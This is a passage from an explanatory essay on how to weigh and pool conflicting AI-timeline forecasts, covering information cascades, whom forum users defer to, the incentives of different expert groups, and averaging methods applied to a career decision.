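A crowd of any size is therefore right about 75% of the time, barely better than one person who relies on her own evidence. If eleven people had instead revealed their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time. In laboratory experiments published in 1997, the economists Anderson and Holt found that such cascades develop consistently, and that some start from misleading evidence and continue after better evidence arrives.

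Better private evidence makes wrong cascades rarer in this model, but Pastine and Pastine show with simulations that this is not true in general.

Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and his co-authors stress. After a thousand people have said yes, a careful observer should still be only 75% sure that yes is right, because she knows that most of them were following the first two. One new piece of public evidence against yes, as strong as one person's private evidence, would lower her confidence to 57%. The next person whose own evidence pointed to no would then say no.

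AI timelines resemble the model in some ways. A newcomer usually hears several well-known dates before she has thought much about the question, often without the evidence behind them. Forecasters also tend to revise in the same direction at about the same time, as several did in 2025 and again in early 2026. They may have been following each other, but they had also all seen the same new AI systems, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

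In other ways, timelines are less prone to cascades. Forecasters often publish their reasons, so later people can see at least some of the evidence. Forecasters can also change their minds and give a year or a probability, while people in the model choose once, yes or no. Someone who reads that everyone expects 2033 and answers 2036 reveals that her own evidence points to a later date. That information is lost only if she rounds her answer to the popular one.

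But the model assumes people know more than they do in real crowds. Everyone in it knows the order in which people chose, and can work out that the later answers contain no new evidence. A forum member who hears 2033 from ten acquaintances doesn't know which of them were copying. If she treats their answers as ten separate opinions, she may become almost certain when she should be only 75% sure.

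### Whom forum users followed in 2022

Clarke suspected that this was already happening. He thought that few of the people who quoted an AI timeline had worked it out themselves, and that all the forums' knowledge of the subject might come from the same ten or so people. In October 2022, at Kokotajlo's suggestion, he began a survey to find out. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum responded. They ranked the three people they deferred to most on timelines.

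Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each of these four got at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

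Even these five people probably represent fewer than five independent opinions. The organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. That leaves three main sources besides the respondents' own thinking: Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and the cluster around Open Philanthropy. Some of the less popular people on the list may also have been deferring to these five.

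The survey can't show how much forum users defer. The respondents chose to take part, and 91 people are a tiny share of the forums' readers. They named the people they deferred to but didn't say how much they relied on each, so the answers don't distinguish someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra from someone who relied on her only slightly. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought they had to give someone else's view before it counted as their own.

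Many respondents may have overstated how independent their views were, since people on the forums admire those who have their own view. One reader suggested that the survey showed only whom people claim to defer to. A respondent later admitted on LessWrong that they may have claimed an "inside view" that was mostly confusion, objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from friends. Even their seemingly independent opinions drew heavily on two forecasts that everyone around them had heard, Cotra's "2040/2050" and Kokotajlo's five to seven years.

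Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and the names would surely be different now. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, did not exist in 2022, and Scott Alexander now says he mostly defers to it. When Epoch AI weighted published forecasts, it gave Samotsvety and Metaculus more weight than the respondents did, and Cotra less. The survey is therefore good evidence that a few people had great influence on the forums in 2022, but not of who has that influence today.

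### Borrowed reasons

The respondent's admission suggests that people may not know when they are deferring. A commenter on Clarke's post describes someone who hears technical reasons for believing AGI is a certain number of years away, and thinks those reasons persuaded her. But she can't judge them, and changed her mind because the speaker seemed knowledgeable. Another user replied that they had done this many times.

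The student can test herself by asking what would change her mind. If she accepts an argument that AGI will come by 2035 because task lengths keep doubling, she should be able to say how slower doubling would change the date. If she can't, she has probably taken the conclusion on trust and memorized the reasons. Trusting the speaker may still be a good choice, but she should then count her belief as the speaker's opinion, not as a second opinion that supports it.

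People also hear arguments that others have selected. Suppose there are ten arguments about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, five on each side, and each would double the odds in favour of its side. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten should stay at 50%. If a friend passes on only three, all for an early date, and she doesn't consider that he may have left others out, her odds rise to 8:1 and her probability to 89%. This can happen even if the friend is honest and just repeats the arguments that convinced him.

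Experts can also choose a field because of what they already believe. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists may have learned something that the others missed, but it is at least as likely that religious people are more drawn to the subject. Similarly, people who expect AGI soon have an unusually good reason to spend years thinking about when it will arrive. Agreement among specialists may therefore not be the result of their research, since many of them may have agreed before they began.

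Another comment on the post warns of the opposite mistake, which the commenter calls anti-deference. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who dislike his views might become even more confident that AGI is near. Under Goldman's formula, that makes sense only if Marcus is more likely to say this when AGI is near than when it is far away. Someone who thinks Marcus knows nothing about the subject should assign his statement a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves their estimate unchanged. The commenter also worries that forum members rarely consult some entire fields, such as the history of technology and mainstream cognitive science. An opinion from one of those fields could be worth more than another from the forums, because it is less likely to repeat the forums' errors.

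### Forecasts that outlive their author's revision

Someone who adopts another person's forecast without understanding the reasons for it can't update it herself when new evidence arrives. She has to wait for the forecaster to revise it and then hear about the revision.

Readers can easily be misled about what an expert currently believes. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on the website Auton AI News on 12 October 2026, reports that Kokotajlo changed his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January, and presents this as his current view. But in April he moved his dates earlier, and in August the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates. The article mentions neither change, so a reader would conclude that Kokotajlo was becoming more sceptical.

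The article also confuses the milestones. Its headline and opening give 2034 as the date for AGI, but further down 2034 is the date for superintelligence, and autonomous coding systems arrive in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 even before the April revision. Lifland's was early 2032, so the article may have mixed up the two men's forecasts.

A reader who has seen both the article and the April update could easily count Kokotajlo twice, as one forecaster who expects AGI soon and another who has lost confidence. That reader should discard the older forecast instead of averaging the two, because the newer one already reflects whatever he still believed in January.

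Cotra's forecasts have also become outdated. The "2040/2050" that the survey respondent remembered combines her 2020 forecast of 2050 with her 2022 forecast of 2040. By November 2023, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 2036. A person who still expects AGI in 2050 because of Cotra is deferring to a forecast she replaced in 2022.

### Saying whom one follows

Clarke suggests that people who haven't formed their own view say whom they are deferring to, and how, instead of just announcing "median 2040". He also suggests that anyone who asks for a timeline ask where it came from. He gives a few examples of good answers. In one, the speaker spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework, got 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most.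 In a third, the speaker has no view of her own and doesn't know whom to follow.

He gives three reasons for the rule. People who hear the same view repeatedly become too confident, and may believe that their community has more or less settled the question. Small groups whose members mostly talk to each other can drift towards the same date for no good reason. People who never explain how they defer don't have to check whether their method makes sense.

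Dellsén points out that a doctor giving a second opinion may be asked to set aside the first diagnosis and report only what she concludes from the symptoms and test results. She may think the first doctor is probably right, but the patient learns more from her separate judgement. Forecasters who publish a similarly independent impression could also say how far they have moved from it, and towards whom. Dellsén argues that even a slight increase in experts' independence makes their agreement more reliable, so they needn't pretend that nobody has influenced them.

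The rule only works if people know whom they are following and are willing to say so. One commenter spent a year asking people, mostly online, where their timelines came from, and many never answered. People who mistake other people's reasons for their own will also sincerely give the wrong answer. But these problems only limit the rule's benefits, and following it takes almost no effort.

It would help if people also gave the date of the forecast they rely on. After several revisions, "I follow Kokotajlo" doesn't identify which forecast the speaker means. If the speaker says "I follow Kokotajlo's forecast from January 2026", a listener can see that it may be out of date. If a student asks ten people for a timeline and six say they took theirs from Cotra, the student should count those six as one opinion and find out what Cotra thinks now. The six people's trust is still modest evidence that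 Cotra is worth listening to.

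## Which group deserves more weight

Once the student knows whom her acquaintances are following, she still has to decide how much to trust published researchers, laboratory staff, forum specialists and superforecasters. A group may predict unusual dates because its members know more than other people, because they gain from a particular answer, or because people who already expect such dates tend to join it. Only greater knowledge is a reason for her to move her own estimate towards the group's.

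Who chooses to join a laboratory can greatly affect how many of its staff expect AGI soon. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young researchers expect AGI by 2035 and the other 800 don't. If 30% of the believers and 5% of the rest take jobs at frontier laboratories, the laboratories hire 60 believers and 40 doubters. Then 60% of the new staff expect AGI by 2035, compared with 20% of all the researchers, before any of them has learned anything at work. The student would learn more from how many of the 100 changed their minds after they arrived, but none of the surveys so far has measured this.

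This doesn't show that the believers are wrong. If AGI is near, the people who noticed first would also be keen to work on it.

### What each group knows and stands to gain

Published researchers know how AI systems work, and surveys reach thousands of them. Most don't earn more if AGI comes sooner. But few have studied when AGI will arrive, and only 10.3% of those who answered in 2023 had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

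In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace defends surveying researchers anyway. Governments have to rely on some view of the future whenever they regulate AI or decide not to, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. But she calls the forecasts rough estimates, and thinks they are usually a better reason to study the subject properly than to act on the exact numbers. Her argument is a good reason to prefer the survey to an official's hunch, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the judgment of someone who has worked on AI timelines for years.

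Academics also have reputations to protect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI, faster each time. A PhD student told the interviewers that people who raise such ideas at universities risk looking like crackpots, and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. A researcher at a frontier company, speaking as an outsider to universities, claimed that academics fear losing funding if they discuss the subject. These pressures probably affect what academics say in public more than what they write in an anonymous survey.

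AI lab staff see new systems early. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and other work on GPT-4 before releasing it, so its employees knew what the model could do about half a year before everyone else. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts for the coming year. It doesn't justify an AGI date decades earlier than other people's, because everyone else soon sees the same system.

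Their head start may grow, however. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reasons for expecting companies to hold them back were that a release would help competitors and that companies would want the scarce computing power for their own research. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one. Outsiders would then have more reason to listen to laboratory staff, though it would be harder to check what the staff say.

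The staff also have money and status at stake. A startup founder told the interviewers that a laboratory has to raise another $20 billion every year and keep its investors' expectations in mind. More sceptical interviewees said this tempts the laboratories to exaggerate. Some laboratory staff said "deep believers" often leave universities to join the laboratories.

Goldman's likelihood ratios show how to allow for such an incentive. Suppose 95% of laboratory staff would say AGI is coming by 2035 if it really is, and 80% would say so even if it isn't. The student, who starts at 20%, should respond very differently to the two possible answers:

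| What the employee says | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will come by 2035 | 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 | 23% |
| AGI won't come by 2035 | 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 | 6% |

The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to academics. If most of them would express doubt about AGI arriving soon regardless of whether it is near, a professor who expects it soon is more informative than one more who doubts it. The student should still ask whether the dissenter has some other motive, such as a quarrel with an employer.

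Former laboratory staff have inside knowledge and no longer draw a salary from the laboratory. But that knowledge goes out of date quickly, they may still own shares, and some may have left because of what they believed about AI. Field and colleagues interviewed four former staff and found mixed views on how clear the path to automated AI research is.

Forum specialists have often worked on AI timelines for longer than anyone else, and they publish their reasoning, so others can find mistakes in it. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take up the subject, and someone whose job is to prepare for AGI would lose standing if it turned out to be a century away. Respondents to AI Digest's survey give some idea of how similar opinions can be in such a community. According to Epoch AI, 90% expected HLMI by 2040, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something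 as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI describes these views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

Someone with those two beliefs has a good reason to prepare for AGI in 2030 even if it probably won't come by then, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. After years of preparing for AGI in 2030, they may start to expect it. Still, AI Digest's respondents forecast the next year's benchmark scores quite well, so their worries don't seem to have badly distorted their judgement of near-term progress.

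Superforecasters earned their title through accuracy. Most finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years, so luck doesn't explain their results. Because they weren't chosen for their opinions about AI, their average is less likely to reflect who wanted to join.

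Superforecasters also seem to work harder at surveys. In LEAP's first three rounds, 47% of their written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. This suggests that they don't just write down the first number they think of, though longer explanations aren't necessarily better.

Superforecasters earned their records on other kinds of questions, mostly about geopolitics, and they did worse than the domain experts on the AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their skill with base rates (how often similar things have happened before) may be less useful for AGI because nothing very similar has happened. That skill should still help them notice when a forecaster relies too much on an exciting story.

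### How much a person's group predicts

If these incentives and habits matter, people in different jobs should give different forecasts. Field and colleagues found such a difference among their interviewees, who included seven current laboratory researchers and nine academics. The laboratory researchers mostly thought that steady improvements would lead to AI that could automate AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. The laboratory researchers had all discussed the subject seriously at work, but one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever think about it.

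The groups disagreed less about whether AI could repeatedly improve itself at all. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most serious and urgent risks from AI. Both groups also had exceptions. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and a laboratory researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion.

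These interviews are better at explaining why people disagree than at measuring how much. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, so some of the apparent difference between universities and laboratories may be due to experience. A language model sorted the interviewees' positions into categories for the charts, and nobody checked whether a second coder would have agreed on the themes.

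By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), with a much larger sample, found few statistically significant differences between groups of experts. It divided its 339 experts into computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and compared every pair of groups on each suitable forecast. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The paper treats the two figures as similar, which slightly understates the gap. But the same panelists appear in many of the comparisons, so a few people with unusual views could account for the excess.

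The panel could easily have missed moderate differences, as the paper acknowledges. A comparison between two groups of about 70 people will miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation roughly half the time. The industry group also poorly represents the frontier laboratories, because only 20 of its 76 members worked at one of five leading AI companies.

LEAP and the interviews also asked about different things. LEAP's early questions covered topics such as electricity use, self-driving taxis and new drugs. An economist and a laboratory researcher could agree on all of these and still disagree about an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 AGI dates gives one median for all the experts, so it can't show whether the laboratory staff among them expect AGI sooner.

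In a separate survey, economists on average thought moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 more likely than slow progress, although many people expect them to be the sceptics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 61.4% chance to either moderate or rapid progress. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compared with 12.6% from the superforecasters and 18.1% from the public.

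The economists differed more from the AI professionals about what would follow. These are the groups' median forecasts of annual growth in the US economy from 2045 to 2049:

| | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even here, the median economist's range for the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%, which includes the AI professionals' 5.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within each one. They also find that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect powerful AI to have different effects, and less because they expect it to arrive at different times.

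The experts who took part may not be typical. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and region changed the results only slightly.

Impressions of what a group believes can also be misleading. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible. But in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia predicted earlier dates for HLMI than the rest did. Both can be true, since HLMI could arrive without an explosion and many people who study in Asia later work elsewhere. Still, someone who heard only the professor would probably have guessed the survey result wrong.

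One group's opinions also influence another's. LEAP asked its experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Those who thought it likely most often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. An outside expert who relies on that statement is partly repeating the laboratory's view.

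### What brings the groups closer together

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in four stages of discussion, according to Hadshar. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. The groups' median dates for advanced AI still differed by 14 years, with the superforecasters at 2060.

Four years later, the order had reversed. LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 and its experts expected it in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same order for when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks. The experts expected this by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037.

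This change seems fairly recent. In LEAP's first three rounds, in 2025, superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in only 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. Drugs were the exception, with superforecasters expecting those discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

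Watching AI improve may therefore have changed superforecasters' minds more than four months of argument did. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the tournament and LEAP defined advanced AI differently and had different participants. But if the explanation is right, it counts in the superforecasters' favor, because advisers are more useful when they change their minds after a surprise.

Researchers can also ask people in advance what would change their minds. In a pilot survey after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, meaning a two-year period before 2029 with at least as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They defined progress as growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power.

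| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

If AI could do month-long research projects better than people, the gap on acceleration would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, nearly all because the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%. Someone who gives 20% before such a result and 20.5% after it must either already expect the result or think it makes little difference. Someone with the superforecasters' two medians can't consistently give the result more than about a 44% chance (8/18), so they would learn a lot from seeing it.

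A good score on RE-Bench, whose problems take people about a day, would not have the same effect. Many people in both groups already expected AI to master that test by 2027. A test can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results or would draw different conclusions from them.

The disagreement was much more persistent over extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and thought AGI would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

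With 18 participants, a few different answers could change these medians a lot, and METR warns that participants sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. METR's experts probably resemble the forum specialists more than the researchers AI Impacts surveys, because the organisers invited people with technical AI experience or experience of forecasting AI, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. Still, like Karger and colleagues' findings among economists and AI professionals, the result suggests that people who disagree widely about how AI will change the world may agree much more about when it will gain particular abilities.

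### Which group to ask about what

Laboratory staff and forum specialists deserve the most weight on what AI will be able to do within the next year or so. The staff see new systems early, and people who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark scores fairly well. A laboratory researcher who describes a specific ability deserves more trust than a chief executive who announces a date, because other people will soon be able to test the ability.

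A civil servant drafting a retraining law needs to know when AI will affect jobs, and so should give more weight to economists. Economists have studied how long earlier technologies took to spread and what slowed them down, though AI might spread differently, particularly if it can do the work of adapting a business to new technology. Staff at AI laboratories know little about why a hospital or a small builder might take ten years to change how it works, and one admitted to Field and colleagues that the laboratories have far less expertise in every field other than AI.

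The date of AGI lies between these two kinds of question, and none of the groups has a strong claim to be trusted on it. Forum specialists seem to deserve somewhat more weight per person than a typical survey respondent, because they have made the sustained inquiry that Hardwig's argument for trusting experts requires. But this extra weight should not be counted again for each person who repeats their view. Superforecasters are a useful check on the specialists because they have less at stake and came to the subject with different habits. They moved their date from 2060 to 2047 as AI improved, so the student is under less pressure to conclude that either the superforecasters are stubborn or the specialists are carried away. Their new date is still more than a decade later than most forum dates.

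Published researchers are useful mainly because there are many of them and most weren't drawn to AI by a belief that AGI is near. Their HLMI date is not very much later than the forums' dates, which makes it harder to dismiss early dates as a peculiarity of the forums. Laboratory leaders should get the least weight per forecast. They may know more than anyone about their own systems, but they have the strongest incentives and often give a date without the reasoning that would let anyone correct for those incentives.

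These judgements are about averages, but the student will often be listening to one person. In LEAP's first three rounds, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. Profession explained very little of those differences, so finding a good individual matters more than finding the right profession. For example, the median expert forecast a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 soon reached it. A quarter of the superforecasters had forecast at least 60% for the same date, so a student who dismissed all superforecasters as too cautious about AI would have ignored some of the people who took fast progress most seriously.

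The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and find out what else they believe. The student could then compare the records of named panelists instead of the reputations of groups, but she would still have to decide how far accuracy in forecasting programming test results carries over to forecasting AGI.

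## How to turn conflicting testimony into a forecast

To decide whether to start a medical degree, the student needs the probability of one event by one year. What she has is forecasts of different events, from groups she partly trusts and that partly rely on each other. She can turn these into a single forecast in six steps:

1. Choose one event and one year that matter for the decision. The student would qualify in 2030 and then spend several years training as a specialist, so she might ask whether machines will be able to do 90% of today's jobs by the end of 2036.
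2. Convert every forecast into a probability of that event by that year.
3. Merge sources that took their views from the same place.
4. Give each remaining source a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
5. Pool the probabilities into one.
6. Repeat the last three steps with other reasonable choices, and report the range of results along with the best guess.

### Converting the forecasts

The second step needs more than a median. Ada and Ben, the two invented forecasters from the first section, both have a median of 2042. Ada gives 10% by 2030, and a straight line from there to 50% in 2042 puts her at 30% by 2036. Ben doesn't reach 10% until 2038, so he must be at 10% or less in 2036. If a source publishes only a median, the student has to guess the rest of the curve, which is a reason to give that source less weight.

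Differences in definition are harder to deal with, but sometimes one event implies another. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do 90% of jobs. Someone's probability of HLMI by 2036 is therefore a lower limit for their probability of the student's event. Their probability that something required for the student's event happens by 2036 is an upper limit.

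The surveyed researchers' answers are the hardest to convert into a single probability. Their 2023 answers about tasks imply roughly a 29% chance by 2036, or about 39% if the whole curve moved five years earlier in 2024, as its median did. Their answers about occupations imply well under 20%, and no calculation can show which set of answers reflects what they meant. The student could start with a number in between and try the low and high estimates in the last step.

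She should also use each source's latest forecast, and lower any that assumes no government will slow AI down.

Even careful conversion will leave a lot of disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Two ways to pool

The simplest method is a weighted average. If source i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the pooled probability is

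P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A source's odds are oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5. The student raises each source's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and turns the answer back into a probability:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and P = O/(1 + O).

In an invented example, three groups, A, B and C, give the event a 60%, 15% and 10% chance of happening by 2036. With equal weights, the plain average is 85/3 = 28.3%. The groups' odds are 1.5, 0.176 and 0.111, and their product is 0.0294. The cube root of that product, 0.309, is the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of 0.309/1.309 = 23.6%.

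The plain average suits someone who thinks one of the groups has understood the question but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for this situation, where a person knows nothing about the subject and has no idea which of two experts to trust. If she thinks each group is equally likely to be the right one, the average is her probability of the event.

The geometric mean of odds works well when all the sources have thought carefully, because an extreme answer then probably reflects extra knowledge. It works badly when an extreme answer reflects overconfidence. Suppose C says 0.01%, about as sure as the forum voter who put the chance of AGI by 2035 below one in 10,000. The plain average falls only to 25%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 2.9%, so one overconfident source largely determines the result.

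Capping the extreme answers can reduce this problem, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%. Adamczewski tried several caps on the AI Impacts data and found that the choice greatly affected the result. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the plain average, but he considers those limits extreme.

The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose A, B and C agree that a new result is three times as likely if the event will happen by 2036 as if it won't. With the geometric mean, the student gets 48.1% whether she updates her old pooled forecast or waits for the groups to update theirs and pools again. With the plain average, she gets 54.3% if she updates her pooled forecast and 47.1% if she pools the groups' updated ones.

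The mistake is keeping the weights equal, not using a plain average. A considered the result more likely than B and C did, so the result is also a reason to trust A more. If the student increases A's weight accordingly, she gets 54.3% both ways.

The geometric mean has done slightly better than the plain average on questions with known answers. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered, and the geometric mean beat the average and the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the plain average (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the method, improving the scores to 0.116 for the geometric mean and 0.122 for the average.

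Those tests pooled many individuals, most of whom presumably had similar ideas of how the world works, but the groups that forecast AGI often disagree about that. Kokotajlo and Erdil know each other's arguments well and still disagree about how AI develops, so at most one of them can be right. The plain average therefore seems the better default for AI timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people could do a lot worse than mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

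### Which choice matters most

The student may not want to trust the three groups equally. The next table shows how the invented forecast changes if she gives A most of the weight, if she gives A the least, and if she learns that B and C both took their numbers from the same report. In the last case, she counts B and C as one source and splits that source's half of the weight between them.

| Weights on A, B and C | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
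|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 41.0% | 36.7% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% (B and C share an origin) | 36.3% | 31.4% |

Changing the pooling method moves the forecast by four or five percentage points, merging B and C moves it by about eight, and changing how much the student trusts A moves it by up to 19. The pooling method therefore matters least, and she should spend her time on the weights.

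Merging groups can raise or lower a forecast. If she had started with four groups, two of them at 60%, and then found that those two shared an origin, merging them would have lowered the plain average from 36.3% to 28.3%. Groups may also share only part of their reasoning. If the errors of B and C had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.3 sources under the earlier formula for effective opinions, instead of one or two, and the average would be 32.9%.

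She could report this as "about 30%, and between 18% and 41% depending on whom I trust". A listener can see from the range how easily her forecast could change. The range is not a margin of error, because A, B and C could all be wrong in the same way.

### Errors that pooling leaves in place

Suppose each source's forecast is off by a shared error b plus an error of its own. Averaging many forecasts mostly cancels the individual errors, but the average is still off by b. If every group has overlooked the same obstacle to AGI, or the same shortcut, adding more groups like them won't reduce b.

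Both pooling methods also give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts. For example, AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad, but no weighting of the forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could have put the chance of that above the domain experts' 8.6%.

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of forecasts even though nobody has made a mistake. The two analysts who had each heard about a different laboratory test both said 25%, but the two results together supported 50%. To calculate that figure, the student would have to know the analysts' starting odds and how strong each result was. She will rarely know this much about AI forecasters, and most of them have seen much the same evidence anyway.

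If the student suspects a shared bias, she can correct for it openly. For example, she may think the groups' poor record on AI benchmarks shows that they still underestimate how fast AI will progress. Multiplying the pooled odds by 1.5 would raise her forecast from 28.3% to 37.2%. The factor of 1.5 is her own judgement, so she should report both numbers so that readers can reject the correction if they disagree.

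She can also look for a source whose errors are likely to differ. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim argues that a community whose opinions are correlated should seek outside views even if they are slightly less accurate on average.

### Decisions when experts disagree

The pooled forecast only matters to the student if it could change what she does. Suppose that, on some scale of her own, she would be 10 points better off with the medical degree than with the job if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036. If it does arrive, she would be 40 points worse off, because she would have spent most of the time before it in training. If p is the probability that it arrives, the degree is worth

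10(1 − p) − 40p

points more than the job. That is 5 points in favour of the degree at a 10% chance and 5 points against it at 30%, so she should choose the degree at 10% and the job at 30%. The two options are equal at 20%.

Nearly every result in the table is above 20%, so the student should probably take the job if she believes A, B and C are the right groups to consult. The pooling method changes the decision only if she gives A the least weight. The plain average (22.0%) then favours the job, while the geometric mean (18.4%) favours the degree.

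Ada and Ben both give a median of 2042, so their pooled median is 2042 whatever weights she uses. That number would not help her choose. Ada's 30% chance by 2036 is a reason to take the job, but Ben's 10% or less is a reason to study medicine.

Ord uses one of Kokotajlo's forecasts from early 2026 to show how much uncertainty a median can leave out. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five. But Kokotajlo put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

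The civil servant could add a clause to the retraining law that releases extra money automatically if unemployment rises sharply. Suppose the clause costs 1 unit to prepare and saves 50 if AGI arrives by 2036. It is then worth adding at any probability above 2%, so her decision is the same whether the chance is 10% or 30%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for jobs policy, because governments can respond to job losses as they observe them. They also advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

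Long projects can also make sense when an early date is fairly likely. Ord used to think there was too little time left to write another book on risks to humanity, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed, because he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at only about one in five.

*Enough about AI timelines, we already know what we need to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone whose plans change with every timeline update should find a more robust plan. This is good advice for people who have such a plan. The student could look for a first year of study that would also be useful in the job, but she eventually has to choose.

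She may also be tempted to plan around whichever date she likes best, since every date seems to have an expert who supports it. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt, since the experts also consider that possible.

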